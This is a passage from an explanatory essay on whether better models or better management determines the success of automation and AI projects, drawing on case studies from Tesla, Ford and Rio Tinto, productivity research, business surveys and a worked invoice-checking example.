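- **Work systems:** whether workers belonged to teams, rotated between jobs, suggested improvements and checked quality themselves.
- **Personnel policies:** how the plant hired and trained people, whether pay depended on performance, and how sharply the plant separated managers from workers.

Plants with small buffers, teamwork and extensive training consistently did better than traditional mass-production plants, even after allowing for how automated they were. The practices predicted performance better in combination than separately. This makes sense because a plant with two hours' worth of parts must stop soon after a faulty batch arrives, and stopping is useful only if workers are trained to find and fix the cause themselves. If they have to wait for a specialist, the stop is just expensive.

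Womack and colleagues, who used the same survey, estimated that automation accounted for about a third of the differences in productivity between plants. But equally automated plants could perform very differently. The most efficient plant had automated 34% of its assembly steps, while the most automated plant, in Europe, had automated 48% and needed 70% more labour to do the same work.

The comparison of car plants has a weakness, because many of the best plants belonged to Japanese companies that also designed their cars to be easy to build. Steel provides a cleaner test. For *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, researchers visited 26 steel plants that all used the same process, and recorded their technology, work practices and output over time. Plants that adopted a whole system of new practices, including teams, training, job security and incentive pay,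 were substantially more productive than traditional plants. Adopting a single practice had no effect.

Both studies support the organisational position's prediction that similar technology will do well in some firms and badly in others. They also suggest that fixing one thing won't always rescue an automation project. A plant that adds a training course but still forbids workers to stop the line may see no benefit, and its managers may wrongly conclude that training doesn't matter.

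### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla bought the Fremont factory in 2010, after NUMMI closed, and repeated some of GM's mistakes there. Car makers had long automated most welding and painting, but people still did most of the final assembly, such as fitting seats, trim and wiring. For its Model 3, Tesla tried to automate much of this work. It also installed a network of conveyors to deliver parts, and highly automated battery module lines at its factory in Nevada.

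Tesla had planned to make 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017, but it made only about 2,400 in the entire final quarter. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in April 2018 that he had made a mistake by automating too much. Tesla removed a conveyor network, and it told shareholders in its first-quarter letter that it had also gone back to manual or partly manual work in parts of the battery line and in two steps of final assembly. It reached 5,000 cars in a week at the end of June, partly by setting up another, less automated assembly line in a large tent.

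Musk's best-known example was a robot that placed fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. It often failed to pick up the soft mats, or it put them in the wrong place. When Tesla's engineers eventually asked what the mats were for, some people thought they reduced noise and others thought they prevented fires. The engineers tested cars with and without the mats, could not hear a difference, and removed the mats and the robot.

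The robot's difficulty with soft material was a technical limit, but the wasted effort had an organisational cause, because Tesla had automated a step without checking whether it was necessary. The conveyors and battery lines are harder to classify. Musk blamed part of the battery problem on a subcontractor whose work Tesla had to redo, including the software.

Tesla missed one of its aims for organisational reasons and the other for technical ones. It could have made 5,000 cars a week on time with the technology it had by using more people in final assembly, as its competitors did, but its managers made the schedule depend on an untested line. Its other aim was a factory that assembled cars with hardly any people. No reorganisation would have achieved that, because the robots of 2018 were not good enough.

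At Fremont in 1984, NUMMI's new managers got better results from mostly the same workers. Tesla's case is partly the reverse, because in 2018 its existing managers got better results with less automation. Tesla was also hiring and learning during those months, so removing machines does not explain the whole recovery.

### What Ford said about its AI

Ford's case is more recent and involves AI. In June 2026 Ford disclosed that over three years it had hired, rehired or promoted about 350 experienced engineers after disappointing results from its automated quality systems. Ford's executives described something more limited than many news outlets did, which reported that the company had fired its engineers, replaced them with AI and then had to take them back.

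Charles Poon, who leads vehicle hardware engineering at Ford, said the company had mistakenly expected that "just introducing artificial intelligence" and giving it Ford's existing design requirements would produce a high-quality product. He said many of Ford's most experienced engineers had retired or left before the company had incorporated their knowledge into its AI systems (Moore, 2026, *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality*). Chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra told Bloomberg that Ford had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted (Solis, *Ford Values Human Expertise Over Machines*).

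These remarks seem to concern different systems, since Poon was talking about designing cars and Galhotra about checking quality. Neither named a defect that the AI had caused or missed, at least in the published quotations, and Ford has released no figures on how well the systems worked.

They also did not say that Ford had dismissed engineers because of AI. That claim appears in coverage such as *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026) and *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026). It could be true of some engineers. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) notes that Poon was vague about why people had left, and that Ford had cut about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020. But a company can lose experienced staff through retirement and ordinary cost-cutting without intending AI to replace them.

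The OECD's database of AI incidents shows how the claim spreads. In its entry *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* (2026), an AI-generated summary says that Ford replaced engineers with AI and links this to 94 recalls. A note on the same page, about a Business Insider article, finds no sign that the AI malfunctioned. Readers who see only the summary would mistake a disputed interpretation for an established fact.

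Calling all 350 engineers "rehired" is also wrong. In a statement printed by Rosenholtz, in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford said it had added them through promotions or "new talent", and the outlet changed its headline and story in response. Ford's statement doesn't mention rehiring, but Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that the group included former employees as well as people from suppliers. Ford has not published how many of the engineers were former employees.

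### What Ford changed

Ford kept its AI systems and had the engineers retrain them and improve how it collects data for them, according to Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans* (2026). Some of the engineers also mentor younger ones who had struggled to maintain quality.

Others do work that no AI system had been doing. Ford (2026) describes veteran engineers who have no daily production duties. Before a design reaches a factory, they look for parts that might fail in compulsory weekly reviews. Previously, staff dealt with defects after they appeared, which Ford's executives call "find and fix".

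Ford also uses AI more widely than the headlines suggest. One system uses ordinary smartphones to photograph hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line, and warns a worker if something looks wrong. Rogelberg reports that Ford uses it in 33 plants, with more than 1,000 cameras. Ford runs over 100,000 AI-powered software tests, which let it recheck all of a car's software after a late change. Ford told Rogelberg that AI was very important to its improvement, "in tandem with deep technical expertise".

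Ford's case is therefore better described as a disappointing start that Ford corrected by adding people than as a failure in any of the three senses. Ford did not abandon the systems or hand all their work back to people, and it believes they now bring a return.

The cause seems mostly organisational. If the written design requirements left out what experienced engineers knew, even a better model could not have learned it from those documents. Ford could have asked the engineers before they left. But Ford changed both its staff and its AI systems, so its recovery does not show that better staffing alone would have made the original systems work. The hiring also began around 2023, so the systems that first disappointed Ford were probably much weaker than current ones. A current model might detect more design faults, even from incomplete requirements.

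### Why Ford's ranking has no single cause

Ford announced the hires as it celebrated ranking first among mass-market brands in a survey by JD Power, a market research company. The survey counts the problems that owners report in their first 90 days with a car, and this year it covered 78,514 owners (JD Power, 2026). Ford had four fewer problems per 100 vehicles than Nissan.

| Problems per 100 vehicles | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
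|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 193 | 152 | −41 |
| All brands | 192 | 175 | −17 |

If Ford had improved only as much as the average brand, it would have scored 176, close to the mass-market average of 177. So 17 points of its 41-point improvement match a general improvement across brands, to which better cupholders contributed most. The other 24 points must have an explanation specific to Ford.

The engineers are one possible explanation, but Ford made many other changes during the same years. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one manager. It replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, involved suppliers earlier in design, and overhauled its software testing. Ford says the work with suppliers helped cut problems at the launch of new vehicles by 30% in a year.

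Software may have mattered more than the headlines about veteran engineers suggest. Ford says it beat the industry average by 11 points on infotainment (touchscreens, phone connections and audio), which is nearly half of its 23-point overall lead, and it attributes the infotainment improvement to software. Engineers who review the design of mechanical parts probably had little to do with that improvement. The new tests and a 40-person software quality team are more likely causes, although Ford hasn't separated their effects either.

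A survey of the first 90 days also can't show how long the cars will last. Ford issued 152 recalls in the United States in 2025, while no other car maker issued more than 53, according to FOX 9's *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts*. Recalls were less frequent in 2026, with 51 by late June, but these covered more than 11 million vehicles, and the number of vehicles recalled was not falling.

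Many of these recalls involve cars that Ford built years earlier, so they don't disprove the improvement. One in 2025 covered Ford Broncos from 2021 and 2022. Galhotra expects recalls to fall as newer cars replace older ones, but would not say when.

Financial results offer a little more evidence. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that falling warranty and recall costs were saving hundreds of millions of dollars. Rosenholtz credits the saving to the rehired engineers, but Farley did not mention them in the fuller quotation that Rogelberg gives. In October, Whiston also judged in *Ford Earnings* (2026) that Ford was controlling its warranty costs well. Lower costs make a real improvement more likely, but they don't show what caused it.

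If Ford's 33 plants installed the cameras at different times, the company could measure the cameras' effect from its own records by comparing defects at plants that had them with defects at plants that did not yet. This comparison would not measure the effect of the design reviews, which affect every plant that builds the same model.

### Why automation makes experience scarcer

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a firm may need experienced people more after it automates. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where automatic systems had taken over much of the control.

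Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The remaining tasks are the ones too difficult for the machine, and nobody has planned them to form a sensible job. The operator usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails, which may be when the situation is most unusual and there is least time to think.

People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Suppose a car plant's inspector used to find three loose hoses per shift. A camera system now catches 99% of them, which leaves the inspector one to find about every 33 shifts. The plant is safer overall, but hardly anyone would spot that hose.

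Skill also fades without practice. An operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be able to do its work well. New operators are worse off because they never learned to do the work by hand. Bainbridge warned that automated systems were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

This explains how a firm can automate successfully for several years and then run into trouble without changing anything. At first, people who know the work correct the system's mistakes. As they retire, nobody replaces their knowledge, and the same system starts to look less reliable. Ford describes veterans leaving and younger engineers struggling, which fits this pattern, but ordinary turnover could have caused the same problem without AI. The Census studies of AI in American factories found a related danger in older plants, which often stopped having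 workers review performance when they adopted AI.

Bainbridge's argument also complicates the technical position. As a system makes fewer mistakes, people get less practice at correcting them, so each remaining mistake may do more damage. She therefore thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training people. The problem disappears only if a system becomes reliable enough to need no human backup, or if its failures do little harm.

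She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The car insurer could do the same by sending clerks a random sample of ordinary invoices to process without the AI system. The insurer would lose a little of the time saved, but new clerks would learn the work, and it could use their results to check the system.

### Driverless trucks and trains in Australia

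Mining shows that a firm can automate a job without later having to give it back to people. Rio Tinto began testing driverless trucks in the iron mines of Western Australia in 2008. The trucks carry ore along mapped routes, and staff supervise them from a control centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Rio Tinto reported that in 2016 each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. These are the company's own figures, but it backed them by ordering more driverless trucks.

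A driverless truck doesn't need meal breaks or shift changes, so the extra hours are easy to explain and count. The task is also unusually suitable for automation, because the trucks repeat the same journeys on private roads and the company controls who else uses them. Rio Tinto changed the mine to suit the trucks, whereas an insurer can't make every garage write its invoices the same way.

Even so, it expanded slowly. At the end of 2017, nine years after the first trial, about a fifth of its nearly 400 trucks in the region were driverless. The slow pace gave it time to fix problems before it depended on the system.

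Rio Tinto had more trouble automating its trains. In 2012 it approved a $518 million project to automate its ore railway, which it expected to finish in 2015. Software problems delayed the project, and the first driverless train didn't deliver ore until July 2018. By then the expected cost had risen to $940 million. The trains now run regularly and no longer stop to change drivers, which used to add about an hour to each journey.

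In 2016 the railway project would have looked like a failure on almost any measure, since it was late, over budget and had produced no return. It supports the delayed-payoff position in one respect, because stopping then would have wasted the money already spent. But the delay came largely from software that did not yet work, so Rio Tinto was waiting for better technology as well as a return. Rio Tinto also had an advantage that many managers of AI projects lack, a precise test of whether the system worked. It had to deliver a loaded train to the port without a driver.

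## Whether better models or better management raises the success rate

Rio Tinto's trains needed better software, and General Motors' Fremont plant needed better management. To find out whether technology or management matters more for AI projects, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. Several studies have looked at the same technology under different management. It is harder to study different models under the same management, because firms that get a better model usually change in other ways too.

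### The same computers under different owners

After 1995, productivity growth sped up in the United States but not in Europe, although firms in both could buy the same computers at similar prices. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) tested whether American management was the reason by studying American-owned workplaces in Britain. These workplaces followed British rules and hired mostly British staff, so being located in America could not explain any advantage they had.

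The data covered more than 11,000 British workplaces between 1995 and 2003. In industries that use computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale, doubling a workplace's computer equipment was associated with 4.9% higher productivity in workplaces owned by American multinationals and 1.2% in others. These figures come from reading a logarithmic scale as percentages. A strict conversion gives about 3.5% and 0.9%, but the American return is still about four times as large.

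Bloom and colleagues used workplaces that changed owners to check whether American firms had simply bought ones that already used computers well. Before the takeover, workplaces that American firms later bought got no more from their computers than the other workplaces did. The higher return appeared two to three years after the American takeovers. This fits the delayed-payoff position, but workplaces with other new owners showed no such gain over the same period, so waiting was not enough. The takeover sample was small, and the difference between American and other multinational buyers was only weakly significant.

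The researchers then measured management directly at 720 firms in seven European countries. Interviewers asked managers open questions about how they hired, promoted and rewarded people and dealt with poor performers, without telling them that the answers would be scored. In the researchers' model, the return on computers depends on this score. In simplified form:

*r* = *α* + *σM*

Here *r* is the percentage rise in output that goes with 1% more computers per employee, and *M* is the management score, measured in standard deviations from the average. If *σ* is positive, better management makes computers more valuable.

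Their estimates were about 0.143 for *α* and 0.145 for *σ*. At a firm with average management, 10% more computers per employee was therefore associated with about 1.4% more sales per employee. The increase was 2.8% at a firm one standard deviation above average and practically zero at a firm one standard deviation below. After they adjusted for management, the American advantage shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

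This correlation supports the organisational position, but firms that manage people well may differ in other ways that help them use computers. The result held when the researchers controlled for staff education and several kinds of software.

### One AI adviser for 640 Kenyan businesses

In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya for the experiment described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). The businesses ranged from fast-food outlets to poultry farms. About half the owners, chosen at random, could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp. The others got a standard business guide, which they hardly used.

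The trial found no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser made owners who had been doing badly nearly 10% worse off and may have made those who had been doing well more than 15% better off.

The weaker and stronger owners asked the adviser similar questions and got similar answers. When Otis and colleagues trained a program to tell from the questions which group an owner belonged to, it did no better than guessing. The groups differed in which of the adviser's suggestions, about two dozen per owner, they followed. The weaker owners more often cut prices or bought advertising, which loses money if sales don't rise enough. The stronger owners picked changes that suited their business, such as using another source of power during blackouts or renting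 out gaming accessories in a cybercafé.

With the same AI model, some owners gained and others lost. However, the researchers randomised access to the adviser but not the owners' judgement, and the stronger owners may also have had more money or better locations. A better adviser might have helped the weaker owners too. This one had no information about a business except what its owner typed, and its instructions were to offer three to five suggestions per question. An adviser designed to request a shop's profit margin first might not have suggested a discount.

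### Teaching start-ups where AI fits

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a more recent trial, which randomised management knowledge among 515 fast-growing start-ups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of them got access to leading AI models, credits to use them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of firms that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

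The start-ups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for labour did not change.

Some start-ups did much more than give staff a chatbot. One field-services start-up replaced the jobs of dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and debt collector with a series of AI modules. Another automated the classification of work, compliance checks and bid pricing without hiring technical staff. Its revenue rose from zero to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

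This is the best evidence so far that a firm can get much more from the same models by changing how it uses them. But the revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a typical firm gained less than the 1.9 figure suggests. The share of start-ups that found paying customers is closer to a success rate. If 50 of 100 start-ups would have found customers anyway, an 18% increase means that 59 did.

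Start-ups are also easier to reorganise than an insurer with old software and twenty clerks who have always worked the same way. No group in the trial got a better or worse model, so it shows that management matters but not that it matters more than the technology.

### Whether more projects reach production with newer models

Nobody seems to have run an equally good trial that gives similar firms different models and then measures their profits. AI agents' scores have risen sharply on fixed sets of tasks, but these don't test the agents inside a firm. Repeated surveys of firms are the closest substitute for such a trial.

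The advisory firm ISG reported one of the largest increases. *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (Jones, 2025) reports that 31% of the AI uses ISG studied had reached full production in 2025, double the share in 2024. ISG asked 400 large firms about their three best-funded pilots. Bakker, also of ISG, says these came to more than 1,200 uses.

ISG's press release *AI Use Cases Double Though Business Outcomes Lag Ambition* (2025) describes the 31% differently, as the share of enterprises with at least one of their three main uses in production. Both descriptions can be true only if each of those enterprises had all three uses in production, which is very unlikely.

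A change in method may also explain part of the doubling. The 2025 study covered all kinds of AI, while the 2024 edition seems to have focused on generative AI. Older kinds, such as sales forecasting, have had longer to reach production.

Even if the survey method and the success rate stay the same, the share of pilots in production would tend to rise as the pilots get older. Suppose half of all pilots succeed and each takes a year. A survey six months after they start will find none in production, and a survey a year later will find half.

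ISG's press release says that firms' data and governance also improved. BizTechReports (2026) cites an ISG finding that AI's share of American firms' IT budgets almost tripled in two years, to nearly 6%. Deloitte found that the share of workers with approved access to AI tools rose from under 40% to around 60% in a year. Any of these changes could bring more projects into production without a better model.

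The research firm Recon Analytics found that the share of companies with AI agents in production rose from 7.2% in August 2025 to 13.2% in December, according to TechRepublic. Few companies can redesign much of their work in four months, so better models and products are a more likely explanation than reorganisation, although some of these companies may have finished pilots they had begun earlier.

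More production has not clearly brought more profit. The consultancy McKinsey asks about both in its annual survey, and Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report these changes:

| Share of respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation is scaling AI | 38% | 44% |
| Large organisation is scaling agents | 27% | 40% |
| AI has had some effect on operating profit | About 37% | 37% |
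| AI accounts for at least 5% of operating profit, with a "significant" impact | About 6% | About 6% |

Other surveys show a similar pattern. Domino Data Lab, which sells software for running AI models, surveyed 639 senior AI leaders. The share reporting a better ability to put AI into production rose from 88% to 93%, but the share whose returns did not outpace their investment stayed at 57%, according to Carrier Management (2026). ISG reports visible operational gains in its 2026 research but no consistent financial value.

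Models improved a great deal between the two McKinsey surveys, but the profit figures stayed flat, which counts against a simple version of the technical position. Better models seem to have helped firms get systems into use without increasing the share of firms that profit from them.

There are other explanations. Firms that have just started to use agents widely may still be in the costly early phase, as the delayed-payoff position predicts. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had limited their use of AI. Firms may also have used the better models for harder work. None of these surveys is known to follow the same projects from year to year, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

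### Ten thousand invoices

Studies so far have changed either the management or, less cleanly, the technology. A worked example can change both. Suppose the car insurer's clerks take five minutes to type each invoice's details into its computer, or about 833 hours for 10,000 invoices.

An AI system could do the typing instead, but the old model misreads 6% of the invoices and a new one 1%. The clerks can check every invoice or a random tenth of them. A check takes three minutes and catches any error. Correcting an error takes 20 minutes if the clerks catch it and an hour if they miss it.

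With the old model and full checks, the clerks spend 500 hours checking and 200 hours correcting 600 errors. The insurer therefore saves only 133 of the original 833 hours. The same calculation gives the other three results:

| Hours saved | Check every invoice | Check one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (6% wrong) | 133 | 223 |
| New model (1% wrong) | 300 | 690 |

The new model alone adds 167 hours, and spot checks alone add 90. Together they add 557 hours, 300 more than the sum of their separate effects.

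The two changes reinforce each other because a check saves less time when there are fewer errors to find. Catching an error saves 40 minutes, the difference between an hour and 20 minutes. If a share *e* of the invoices is wrong, the average check saves 40*e* minutes and takes three. The average check saves 2.4 minutes with the old model and 0.4 with the new one, so skipping it gains the insurer only 0.6 minutes with the old model but 2.6 with the new one.

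Checking every invoice is worthwhile when more than 7.5% of them are wrong (3 ÷ 40). If the old model had misread 10%, switching to spot checks would have lost the insurer 150 hours. Whether spot checks are good management therefore depends on the model's error rate.

The answer also depends on how serious the mistakes are. If each missed error took five hours to sort out, spot checks would lose the insurer 2,070 hours with the old model and save it only 30 with the new one. A manager may therefore be right to insist on full checks, even when the checks use up most of the time the AI system saves.

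Few firms have moved to spot checks. In a Deloitte survey, only 12% of respondents let AI run a whole process while people audited the outcomes instead of approving each step. 69% gave AI no autonomy or limited it to low-risk, reversible actions. Some of these firms are probably cautious for good reason, but others may have kept the checks they designed for a worse model after buying a better one.

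### Dividing the credit

The order in which the insurer makes the two changes determines how much credit each seems to deserve:

| Order | Gain from new model | Gain from spot checks |
|---|---|---|
| New model first | 167 hours | 390 hours |
| Spot checks first | 467 hours | 90 hours |

A consultant who introduces spot checks after the new model arrives can truthfully claim credit for 390 hours, and a software vendor who supplies the new model to an insurer already using spot checks can claim 467. These claims total 857 hours, but the two changes together add only 557.

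The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing such a gain, averages each change's contribution over the possible orders of making the changes. It attributes 317 hours (57%) to the model and 240 (43%) to the spot checks. This split is a poor guide to what the insurer should do, because changing only the model gains 167 hours, not 317.

Even the cause of a failure can depend on something other than the model or the management, such as the system's price. Suppose the insurer starts with the old model and full checks, and counts the project as a failure if the system costs more than the time it saves is worth.

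| Cost of the system, in hours of clerks' time | New model alone | Spot checks alone | Both | Cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Organisational and technical |
| 250 | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Technical |
| 400 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Neither alone |

The clerks and the errors are the same in every row. At 400 hours, a manager who tries the new model will conclude that the technology was not the problem, and one who tries spot checks will conclude the same about the organisation, but both would be wrong to give up.

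When causes combine like this, there is no single answer to which one is the main cause, but the answer is clearer if the question is about either change over time or differences between firms. For example, if all insurers already check every invoice and then get the new model, each saves 167 more hours than before, and the whole improvement is due to the new model.

If some insurers use spot checks and others don't, their savings differ by 90 hours with the old model and 390 with the new one. Better technology has made management matter more, because good and bad managers now get very different results from the same system. It can therefore be true both that AI projects succeed because models improved and that some firms do better because of how they are run.

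The estimates from Bloom and colleagues show the same pattern, since well-managed firms got more from each additional computer. So do the results of the start-up trial, if the firms at the top were also the best run. If AI projects generally work this way, better models will raise the average return but also widen the gap between firms. The gap need not widen everywhere. With a model that makes no errors and needs no checks, a project could succeed even at an insurer whose managers had given no thought to checking, provided the insurer stopped checking the model's output.

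### Whether agents could do the organising

The distinction between better models and better management is less clear if AI systems can do some of the managing. An agent could time each step of the insurer's work, find the bottleneck and list the kinds of invoice that cause disputes. It could also calculate how many invoices are worth checking and lower that number as errors become rarer. A more capable system would then prevent failures that the insurer can now prevent only by reorganising, so those failures would also have a technical cause.

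All the start-ups had leading models and could have asked them where AI might fit into their work, yet those that did not study the case studies found fewer uses. They may not have asked, or the answers may have been less useful than examples of what real firms had done. A future agent might point out such uses without being asked, and it seems a model could explain everything in the case studies.

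The Kenyan trial suggests that advice is not enough, because the owners still had to choose among the suggestions. An agent with access to a shop's sales records could test a discount for a week and end it if profits fell, which the WhatsApp adviser could not do. That might help the weaker owners most, since they were worse at choosing. But if the agent chose as badly as they did, it would carry out its bad choices faster.

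Some organisational work needs authority as well as ability. At Weave, the fashion company whose managers disagreed about staffing, only the executives could settle whose goal came first. They could let an agent decide, but store managers who ignored a spreadsheet from the finance team might ignore an agent too.

Similarly, an agent can work out that spot-checking invoices would save the insurer another 390 hours with the new model. But about 90 wrong invoices would then go through unchecked, and someone at the insurer has to accept that and answer to the customers and garages affected.
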